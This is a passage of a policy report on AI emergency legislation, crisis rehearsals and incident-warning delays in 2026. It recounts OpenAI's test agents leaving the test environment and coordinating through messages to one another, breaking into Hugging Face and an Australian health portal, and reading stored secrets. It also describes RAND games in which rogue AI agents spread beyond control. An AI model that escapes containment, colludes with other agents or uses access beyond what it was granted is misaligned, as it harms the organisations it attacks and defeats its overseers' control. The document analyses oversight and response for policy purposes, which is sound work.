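The bill would also require the largest developers to give government-licensed independent assessors access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. This part would take longer to set up than the emergency power, because the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If Congress passed the bill on the first day of a 12-month window, the assessors might not start work until halfway through it. A forum critique, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, raises a doubt about the office that would have to write the licensing rules.

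The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the relevant section of the FRONTIER Act, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company could cite the conflict to challenge a Homeland Security shutdown, and a court would have to settle the dispute during the emergency.

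Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would stop the training and modification of models above 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. The pause would start when the bill became law, so no official would have to recognise an emergency first. But an administration could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty. Read literally, the ban on modifying models would also stop a developer from retraining a faulty one. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reported that people could face up to 20 years in prison for violating it.

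The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of Congress announced on 9 September, is one of the milder proposals. It would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The leading AI companies have signed the White House accord, which gives nobody the power to order a pause. Industry lobbyists have focused instead on whether a federal law should override state ones.

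### A window that hasn't opened fully

The summer of 2026 partly fits Kingdon's account. The published text of the Kill Switch Act has a file date of 13 July, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so Lieu had a draft ready when the attack drew attention. The FRONTIER Act came out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, describes the seven weeks from that draft to a formal bill as fast for Congress on any subject.

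Neither bill had become law by early December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Proposals to address the problem existed, but they lacked political support. President Trump said the idea that AI would take over was a hoax, and the Speaker of the House said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

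In the November midterms, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with those numbers it would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted in favour. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds interest in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Associated Press also expects passing one to be difficult. Lieu wants his bill passed before the old Congress ends on 3 January, when all unfinished bills lapse.

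Even if Congress passes a law, the government might not use it. Under both House bills, a secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to, and the secretary works for a president who has ruled out slowing AI down. A draft could reduce this problem by making a temporary halt the default. For example, a warning from a licensed assessor could halt the activity for seven days unless the secretary cancelled the halt and published the reasons.

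Officials can also act under laws they already have. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The controls took the models off the market quickly, but as a side effect of restricting foreign nationals' access. They included none of the bills' conditions for lifting an order, and they restricted who could use the models, not what Anthropic could train.

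A president can sign an executive order faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, according to The Standard.

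### Would Europe's rules still bind?

The EU's AI Act already sets binding rules for the most capable general models, and a code of practice published in 2025 describes how developers can comply. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its revenue and, for a serious breach, keep its models off the European market. Enforcement began in August 2026.

The AI Futures Project thinks these threats will weaken during crunch time. The best models will become more expensive to run without being much better at everyday tasks, so selling them will be less attractive. Developers will also get more value from using their chips to run the models internally and speed up AI research. They will then release fewer of their best models in Europe, and officials will receive fewer reports, because the code requires them only for models on the European market. A company that expects to build AGI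 soon may not care about a fine. It could refuse to pay on national security grounds or leave Europe altogether. It wouldn't need Europe's data centres, since Europe has less than 7% of the world's AI computing power.

This argument depends on how long crunch time lasts and how close the leading companies are to each other. The AI Act bases the largest fine on worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, so a company that stopped selling in March would still face a fine based on a full year of sales. If crunch time lasted several years, the maximum fine would shrink with the company's revenue. If the leading companies are a month apart, as Cotra expects, each will probably keep selling to pay for more chips, and Europe will keep its influence for longer. The AI Futures Project's case is strongest for a single company with a long lead and plenty of money.

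Some effects of the code could outlast the threat of fines. A company that has studied how its models could cause harm has little reason to discard the results, and it would still have its safety staff and security measures. It would also have written descriptions of those measures and forecasts of when its models will reach the next risk level, which the US government could request in an emergency and get at once. Safety practices are less certain to last than documents, because keeping a safety team takes money and computing power that the company could use to develop AI faster.

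The code's biggest gap concerns models that a company uses only internally, because European officials would probably have to infer their existence from indirect evidence. The FRONTIER Act closes this gap on paper, since its emergency orders cover internal use and the company's home government would enforce them. But fines might not deter companies under American bills either. At $10 million a day, defying an order for a year would cost $3.65 billion, which a company might accept if it expected to win the race. The bill also threatens people who wilfully violate an order with up to ten years in prison, a penalty that executives can't pass on to shareholders.

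### Objections and drafting remedies

Drafters tend to prepare for the last crisis, or for one they can easily picture. The Kill Switch Act doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a test. A lawyer could argue that the attack still counts, because the bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the question but doesn't answer it. The FRONTIER Act covers models in development, but the secretary would have had to find a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which may be hard to show for that attack. In August a Democratic representative, Suhas Subramanyam, proposed adding rules to the bill on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER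 Act*). This is a sensible response to the previous incident, but it might not help in a different kind of crisis.

One remedy is to define the purpose tightly and leave the choice of tools open, as the 2008 law does. A draft AI law could require a finding of grave danger but allow any proportionate restriction, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Drafters can also check the text against past and imagined incidents before they introduce it, which takes an afternoon and would have exposed the testing exception. A broad choice of tools gives officials more ways to abuse the power, so the power needs stricter time limits.

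Emergency powers often outlast the emergency. In 2006 Congress made permanent most of the PATRIOT Act powers that it had set to expire. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, but President Carter declared one over Iran in 1979 and presidents kept renewing it for more than 45 years. An expiry date helps little if renewal is a formality. The FRONTIER Act requires a new written finding every 90 days, which is better than requiring only a signature, but it doesn't limit the number of renewals. The Kill Switch Act has no expiry date.

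A stricter draft would require a vote in Congress after the second renewal. That works for a bank panic, which fades, but a misaligned model is as dangerous on day 91 as on day 1, and the order restraining it would lapse if Congress deadlocked. One solution is to let the power to issue new orders expire unless Congress votes to keep it, while existing orders stay in force until the company fixes the stated fault. The FRONTIER Act already requires each order to state the conditions for lifting it.

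Money also influences which drafts are ready and what they contain. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants federal law to override state AI laws. The group estimates that this would save the government about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas, including outside audits. A state that wanted stricter audits after an accident would have had to wait for Congress to act.

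Industry doesn't always win, though. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that would keep any state law stricter than the federal one. She had published the first draft in June, so people who objected to how it treated state laws had five months to press for the change. Publishing early is the best remedy available, but only a partial one, because well-funded groups can use those months too.

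Drafters can also keep the emergency power in a short bill of its own. Congress added a package of tax breaks to the 2008 bank rescue, including one for makers of children's wooden arrows. An AI emergency bill that also decides what happens to every state's AI laws would attract far more expensive additions, and opponents of those clauses would have a reason to hold up the emergency power, which might be needed within days.

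## Do rehearsals improve the response to real crises?

People usually discover the faults in an emergency law, stopping rule or staffing plan when they first have to use it, but a rehearsal can reveal some of them earlier. Hospitals, armies and governments have rehearsed emergencies for decades, and people who work on AI have started to do so in the past few years. Most of the evidence on whether rehearsals help concerns health emergencies, and researchers have rarely been able to check it against a real emergency.

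### How a tabletop exercise runs

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions in an invented crisis without carrying them out. RAND, an American research organisation, uses a two-hour version called a "Day After" game. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the game runs when the crisis involves AI.

Ten to sixteen players play the American president's most senior security officials, and they don't need to prepare. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. In the first turn, the players get intelligence reports and news of a crisis, question an expert, and discuss the options their imaginary staffs have drawn up. They then agree on what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, the facilitator moves the story forward with new facts, and the players decide again. Notetakers record the discussion,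 and researchers combine the notes from several runs into an after-action report. The report covers the questions the players were trying to answer, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks they wanted someone to write.

An organisation that rehearses its own plan needs a more practical after-action report that lists what went wrong, who will fix each problem and by when. Some organisations hold one debrief straight after the exercise and another a few weeks later, when participants have had time to think.

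People run exercises to train participants, to find gaps in a plan, or to persuade participants that a problem is serious. It is hard for one exercise to do all three well. Staff who are learning their roles need a plan that mostly works, but an exercise meant to find gaps succeeds if part of the plan fails. An exercise meant to persuade needs a frightening story and influential guests. A minister might leave it shaken and fund work on the problem without having learned any procedure. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* and found that most of the exercises had several aims. They recommend choosing one main aim early, because the scenario, the questions and the way of judging success all depend on it.

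### What health researchers have measured

Researchers often use the Kirkpatrick model, which sorts the effects of training into four levels: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently afterwards, and whether results improve. Most of the evidence on exercises is about the first two. In 2017, Skryabina et al. reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises and found that participants felt better prepared and understood their roles better, and that organisations identified gaps in their plans. Only a few studies had looked at the response to a real emergency. Eight years later, Chambers et al. still described the effect on real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research. Only six of the 15 studies they reviewed reported enough about their methods to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

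*Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* is typical of the evidence. It describes a tabletop exercise held in several countries, after which more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but nobody had tested them, and people tend to rate an event generously when they have just spent time on it. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries reported that rehearsing together had improved their response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. This is more relevant because it concerns a real crisis, but it is still the countries' own opinion. Participants in those exercises also rated them lowest for finding important gaps.

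Health agencies sometimes use performance in exercises as a proxy for performance in real emergencies. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, explain that real emergencies are too rare to provide enough data, but that exercises have been evaluated inconsistently and there is little research showing that performance in them predicts performance in an emergency.

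One study came unusually close to testing that step. In March 2017, Manchester's health services held two exercises on mass-casualty incidents. In May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 needed hospital treatment. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing. Thirty-six of them had been in a recent exercise.

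The two groups differed on only one of 18 main measures. Those who had rehearsed rated how well their training had prepared them at 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 for the other group. Chance would often produce one apparent difference among so many comparisons, but this one was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The groups' scores for how well they had performed, 4.06 and 3.94, were too close to tell apart. The groups were also about equally likely to say that their role had been clear.

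Skryabina and colleagues call their results strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. That seems too strong, since the survey measured people's opinions of themselves, and those who attended exercises may already have been keener on emergency work. The survey could also understate the benefit, because staff who hadn't rehearsed could follow colleagues who had, which would make the two groups' scores more alike. The interviews are better evidence. One exercise tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take, and a clinician said that nobody would have dared to use it on the night without that test. Staff had also found and fixed problems with the blood supply before the attack. A surgical decision-maker had learned to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and believed that this saved lives.

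The type of exercise seemed to matter. One was a one-day tabletop discussion, and the other was a simulation in which ambulance and hospital staff made their usual decisions in real time about invented patients. Of the 28 people in the simulation, 24 said it had improved their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 in the discussion, and three of those five had attended both. The simulation didn't need to look real; it used the Emergo Train System, in which staff move symbols for patients and equipment around on boards. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that such simulations can teach many of the same things as full-scale exercises for much less money. Making the actual decisions under time pressure may have been what helped, though the numbers in Manchester are small and the tabletop discussion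 was mainly for commanders.

Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. One staff member said they panicked for a couple of minutes, found the card listing their tasks, and then worked "like clockwork". They weren't sure it would have gone the same way six months after the exercise.

### Rehearsals before a disaster

In May 2016 Manchester's emergency services rehearsed a terrorist attack at a shopping centre. An officer in the police control room had too many tasks to keep the ambulance and fire services properly informed, and the police didn't correct the problem. A public inquiry found that it recurred after the Manchester Arena bombing, when fire crews took more than two hours to reach the scene.

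In July 2004 about 300 American officials spent eight days in Louisiana planning for Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the real city 13 months later. Some of the planning helped rescuers decide where to take people from the water and where to set up temporary medical sites. But officials hadn't finished the plan for moving stranded people out of the city, partly because the federal emergency agency lacked the money for some follow-up workshops. Thousands waited for days at the Superdome stadium and the convention centre. The evacuation before the storm went much better than in the invented scenario, but that may be partly because officials had revised the evacuation plan after a real hurricane, Ivan, jammed the roads in September 2004.

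Britain rehearsed a flu pandemic in October 2016, in a three-day exercise called Cygnus with more than 950 participants. Officials concluded that the country's plans and capacity couldn't cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. Evidence to the public inquiry into Covid-19 showed that they had completed only eight by June 2020. Meanwhile, the government had moved many of the planners to preparations for a no-deal Brexit.

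Cygnus did help with legislation. Officials drafted a pandemic bill after the exercise and later adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which went from introduction to royal assent in six days in March 2020. They were much less prepared for mass testing and contact tracing because they had planned mainly for influenza. A smaller exercise in 2016, called Alice, had dealt with a coronavirus and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but it didn't change the government's main plan.

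The United States government ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019, with 19 federal agencies and 12 states taking part. In the scenario, a flu virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge. They also found that the country had set aside too little money and protective equipment, and couldn't quickly make more of the equipment. Officials drafted a report in October. The first American case of Covid-19 was confirmed in January 2020, and the same problems appeared within weeks.

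Crimson Contagion clearly left too little time to act, because no government could have built mask factories in the three months between the report and the virus. Britain had more than three years after Cygnus, so lack of time is a poor excuse there. In Manchester, hospital staff fixed a problem with the blood supply in two months because the people who noticed it could change the procedure themselves. Improvements that needed money or a decision from someone who hadn't attended the exercise tended to wait, and other priorities displaced them. Chambers and colleagues therefore want people who can make the changes to help review an exercise. *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness*, which examines large national exercises, also concludes that they help only if somebody carries out the recommendations.

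### Rehearsing an AI crisis

In June 2024 the American government's cybersecurity agency held a four-hour exercise at Microsoft's offices in Virginia on responding to an AI security incident. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 AI experts took part, including staff from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. They practised passing information about threats between companies and government. The agency didn't disclose the scenario.

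RAND has since become the most active organiser. It reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of games on its Infinite Potential platform (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at all intellectual tasks). Its published reports cover five sets of games. RAND expects American policy on very advanced AI to develop mainly through responses to crises, because the effects are too uncertain for lawmakers to address in advance.

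| Crisis | Games | Dates | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI agents attack computer systems | 4 | Published 2025 | 10 to 16 as senior security officials |
| Five scenarios, including a cyber attack and disputes over energy | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Mixed |
| Economic disruption from AI | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Usually 10 to 16 from government, business and civil society |
| Foreign influence campaign | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Former officials, academics, law students, RAND staff |
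| Criminals misuse a national AI model | 3 | Published July 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France |

The two sets of 26 share a scenario and overlap in time, so they may include some of the same games.

RAND describes the mixed set as preparation for a period when governments might lose social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control. Its clearest published account of AI escaping control comes from the four games by Smith and colleagues. Players first faced a huge cyber attack of unknown origin, and they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's computers for unknown reasons. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread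 so far. Players asked for faster ways to trace an attack, backup systems for water and power, and a plan for finding infected machines and shutting them down.

The games on economic disruption and foreign influence led to much broader requests. In nearly every session of the economic games, players feared that AI would replace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could handle. Income tax revenue also fell just as the government needed to spend more. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games recommends tracking the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending that starts once job losses pass a set threshold. In the games on foreign influence, China exploited anger over lost jobs and AI safety, and the crisis escalated to physical attacks on AI facilities. Players struggled to tell protest from sabotage in time to respond, according to RAND's *Infinite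 Potential* report on the seven games, which recommends clearer authority for federal and state officials and closer work with allies.

In the European games described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), officials played cabinet members whose government had a conflict of interest because it had funded a leading AI model that criminals were now using for attacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage. Officials spent time arguing about whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk, and players in several sets asked for independent technical staff in government to check it.

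Other organisations use longer scenarios. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, players act for companies and governments in a race to build advanced AI over about a decade. Its facilitators ran 43 games over four years and repeatedly saw racing make the game world less stable. Players often reached international agreements, but these were fragile. The AI Futures Project used about 25 tabletop exercises, typically with one player speaking for the AI systems, when it wrote *AI 2027*. The exercises helped its writers notice moves they might otherwise have missed, which is a good use of a game when nobody has a plan to test yet.

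AI companies also rehearse, mostly in private. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyber attack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected such an event within six to 12 months.

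The planning includes testing worst cases but is mainly about educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians turn to after a disaster. In Kingdon's terms, they are preparing proposals for the next policy window. This is sensible, and other people drafting AI laws do the same. But it prepares a company for the aftermath of an accident rather than for preventing one, and it gives the company an advantage over groups that can't afford to brief Congress. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating them as inevitable, which is too general to show whether they practise shutting down a model. Anthropic declined to comment.

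### What a game can show

Games are good at revealing questions that players can't answer. Officials from three European countries, for example, all got stuck on what counts as a national crisis, which is useful to know because a government can settle that question before a crisis. It also helps to know that players choose incompatible responses before they know who is attacking. These findings don't depend much on whether the scenario is likely.

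Other results come from the scenario. RAND wrote a story in which China exploited public anger and the campaign escalated to violence, so the games aren't evidence of how likely that is. Similarly, players in a game about economic disruption will worry about jobs. The players' wish for playbooks also comes partly from the method, because RAND designs the games to learn which playbooks players think somebody should write. Coefficient Giving and other funders concerned about AI risk supported some of this work, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

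Organisers can also change the rules during play. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, a retired general playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet with a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command in protest. An AI company that rehearses a loss of control may be tempted to do the same if the players acting as the AI win early.

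The choice of players matters too. People who accept an invitation to a game about rogue AI probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline, and law students may not act like the officials they represent. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that wargames have few runs, uncontrolled variables and no proper baselines for comparison. It also warns that players are strongly biased towards action, unlike people in real crises. This bias is a problem when the question is whether a government would act at all. For example, a president who has ruled out slowing AI down is unlikely to behave like a player who signed up for a two-hour emergency exercise.

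A few runs are weak evidence even if the players are typical. If every group in a set reaches the same conclusion, the share of all possible groups that would agree could still plausibly be as low as 47% with four games, 65% with seven or 89% with 26. These are the lower limits at 95% confidence, calculated as 0.05^(1/n) for n games. More runs reduce the role of luck, but they don't help if the scenario steers every group toward the same conclusion.

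RAND's Rich Girven sees the games as a way to get feedback on policies before a real crisis, and compares this with the feedback that keeps a machine under control. The comparison only partly fits, because a machine gets feedback from the world, whereas a player in a game gets it from a facilitator who is guessing.

### Measuring whether rehearsal helps

A good study would compare teams that had rehearsed with similar teams that hadn't, and test both in a situation that neither had seen. It could work like this:

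1. Recruit teams of the people who would really respond, such as a developer's on-call staff or officials in a ministry, and assign them to two groups at random.
2. Have one group do a two-hour exercise. The other spends two hours reading the same plan, so that any difference comes from the rehearsal and not from the extra time.
3. Three months later, give every team an unexpected simulated incident that differs from the rehearsed one.
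4. Record how long each team takes to tell the right person, to decide and to give a working stop order. Include harmless incidents, so that a team can't score well by stopping everything.
5. Have judges who don't know which teams rehearsed assess the decisions.
6. Test some of the teams again after a year to see how quickly the benefit fades.

By the usual standards of evidence, a study needs about 16/d² teams in each group, where d is the benefit of rehearsal divided by the typical spread between teams (the standard deviation). If rehearsal improves the average by a full standard deviation, 16 teams in each group are enough, but if it improves the average by half a standard deviation, each group needs 64. With 12 people per team, the smaller study would have 384 participants. At four hours each, they would spend about 1,500 hours in total, less than one person's working year. RAND has already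 run far more games than this study would need.

In a trial published in 2013, 17 operating-theatre teams handled 106 simulated emergencies, sometimes with a crisis checklist and sometimes without. They missed 6% of the essential steps with the checklist and 23% without it. The researchers could compare each team with itself because they could take the checklist away. They couldn't have made a team forget a rehearsal, so a study of training needs separate trained and untrained groups. Such a study would still use simulated emergencies, but it would at least measure what people do, which is the third level of the Kirkpatrick model.

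Most developers don't have 32 separate teams, but they can still test themselves. In 2015 and 2016, New York City's health department sent actors with symptoms of dangerous infections to 49 hospital emergency departments without warning the staff. In about four out of five of the 95 visits, staff gave the patient a mask and isolated them. They were much less likely to do so when they had not asked about recent travel. A department could learn things from one visit that a day of discussion might not have revealed, and it knew to practise asking about travel.

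An AI developer could test its stopping rules in the same way by planting a false alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. When OpenAI's model reached the internet in September 2026, the company took more than two hours after the alarm to stop the run. A planted alert in August might have revealed the delay. The developer would need to practise the stop on a small run to avoid losing expensive work. It would also need to plant alerts rarely, because staff who expect a drill may ignore a real alert.

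AI safety groups could run fire drills even more cheaply. A nonprofit of 12 people might get a message one Monday telling it to act for three days as if a leading developer had just declared crunch time. Its staff would have to decide which projects to drop, assemble a quorum of the board, log in to their reserved computing power, and run their tests on an existing model they haven't used before. At the end they would count the hours to the first usable result and list whatever caused delay, such as an expired contract or a password known only to someone on holiday. Three days a year is a little over 1% of the group's working time, and its members could fix most of the problems by Friday.

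Funders and governments could practise their slowest steps. A funder could try to send a small grant through its emergency procedure within 48 hours. A government with a reserve of AI specialists could call everyone in it and ask who could start on Monday and for which employer. Such a call would have shown early on that many of Britain's returning doctors and nurses had no employer waiting for them. These drills test the parts of a response that people can measure now, but they can't show whether a president would sign the order or whether a much more capable AI would let anyone stop it.

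## How fast could developers, researchers and officials warn one another?

A drill can also measure how long a warning takes to reach somebody who can act on it. In 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers several times, and many of the dates are now public, so some real delays can be measured. In the lead-time test, a warning shortens the detection delay for everyone who hasn't yet noticed the problem.

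### How long warnings took in 2026

In the table, a dash marks a missing date.

| Incident | Breach | Developer knew | Developer told those affected | Public learned of the developer's role | Time from breach to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 98 days |
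| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | – | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's breach | May | – | – | Confirmed in September | 3 to 5 months |

The true delays are probably worse, because the table can only include incidents that somebody found.

In the Hugging Face case, the earliest warnings stayed inside OpenAI. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff on call traced a monitoring alert to a test of hacking ability but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July security staff investigated an outage and removed the agents' access to the affected software. Testing restarted two days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how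 significant the agents' messages were.

On 6 July, the day after it opened the investigation, OpenAI reported a flaw in the affected software to its maker, JFrog. The software industry has a routine for reporting flaws, so OpenAI's staff knew whom to tell and what to include. They had no comparable routine for reporting that agents in separate tests were cooperating.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face noticed, shut them out, told law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the attacker as an autonomous AI system, but Hugging Face didn't know which model ran it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

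On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, according to OpenAI's technical report. The companies matched their evidence on the day they compared it.

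*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, in The Straits Times, gives a similar account from Reuters' sources. They said someone had alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed its part in the attack, and that the two companies first discussed it on or around 20 July. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were.

The agents were still active in OpenAI's network after 13 July, and on 19 July they gained control of part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. If Hugging Face had been able to ask every large developer on 16 July to check its logs, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before that happened. This depends on when Hugging Face found the server's name and whether anyone would have recognised what it meant.

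The details became public in stages. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information, while OpenAI promised a report once it had finished its review. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July and that OpenAI added a few details a day later, including that the agents had got into four accounts on four services. On 26 August, OpenAI published its full report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

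Even those reports didn't cover everything. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later found that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May. Two outside experts agreed that this fitted the agents' known behaviour. OpenAI said it had disclosed the events of that day and had privately told Hugging Face about Wiedermann-Moeller's findings. But the first public account of any of the May activity came 15 weeks after it happened.

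OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach by its agent at least four weeks after discovering it. The agent had broken into a portal for health spending statistics while researching that subject. OpenAI found the breach in a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. The portal held no patient records, and Australian ministers called the impact minor. Some reports, including KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), date the breach to July, but OpenAI's emails and other reports date it to June.

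Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails that a minister released in November. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email 35 and a half hours later. They spent the following Monday checking whether the weakness it described was real. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. According to KBIA, officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The prime minister announced the breach two days later.

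In the Hugging Face case, nine of the ten days passed before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. In the Australian Medicare case, detection took up to 55 of the 98 days, telling the government took at least 29, and the government's own handling took 14. Faster messages alone would therefore have saved less than half of that delay. At the near-fivefold pace in the invented history used earlier, software efficiency would double about two and a half times in 98 days, so the company would have replaced the model long before officials read about it.

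### The channels and what they carry

Developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models or safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and new abilities that could help cause large-scale harm. Sharing is voluntary, and the agreement covers only members, so a hospital or small software company that an AI agent has attacked gets no warning through it.

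Government cyber security agencies and police can quickly pass on a victim's description of an attack, but the victim usually doesn't know who the attacker was. In July, law enforcement had Hugging Face's report, while OpenAI had the records of its agents' activity. In OpenAI's account, the attack was linked to its agents through its own alert and its call to Hugging Face, not through the police report.

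Laws now require some reports. The deadlines below run from when the developer learns of the incident.

| Rule | What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cyber security breach, including theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |
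| California | Immediate danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

The AI Futures Project considers such reporting duties useful because officials may see an attack without knowing that an AI was involved. If a model had escaped and was copying itself without doing visible damage, the group sees no obvious way for officials to find out unless the developer told them. But the deadlines start only when the company knows about an incident, so they would not have shortened the weeks in which OpenAI hadn't noticed the Medicare breach.

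Evaluators who work inside a developer don't have to wait for the company to write a report. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators and OpenAI promised to match it, which led to OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November. These evaluators could see an internal argument about an alert as it happened, but whether anyone outside hears about it depends on their contracts. A delay like the one before METR and Redwood published their review of OpenAI's systems is acceptable for a study, but an evaluator who sees a model escaping needs permission to call a named official the same day. Evaluators also see only what their job covers. Apollo's six people at OpenAI are there to study four questions, and monitoring alerts overnight isn't part of their job.

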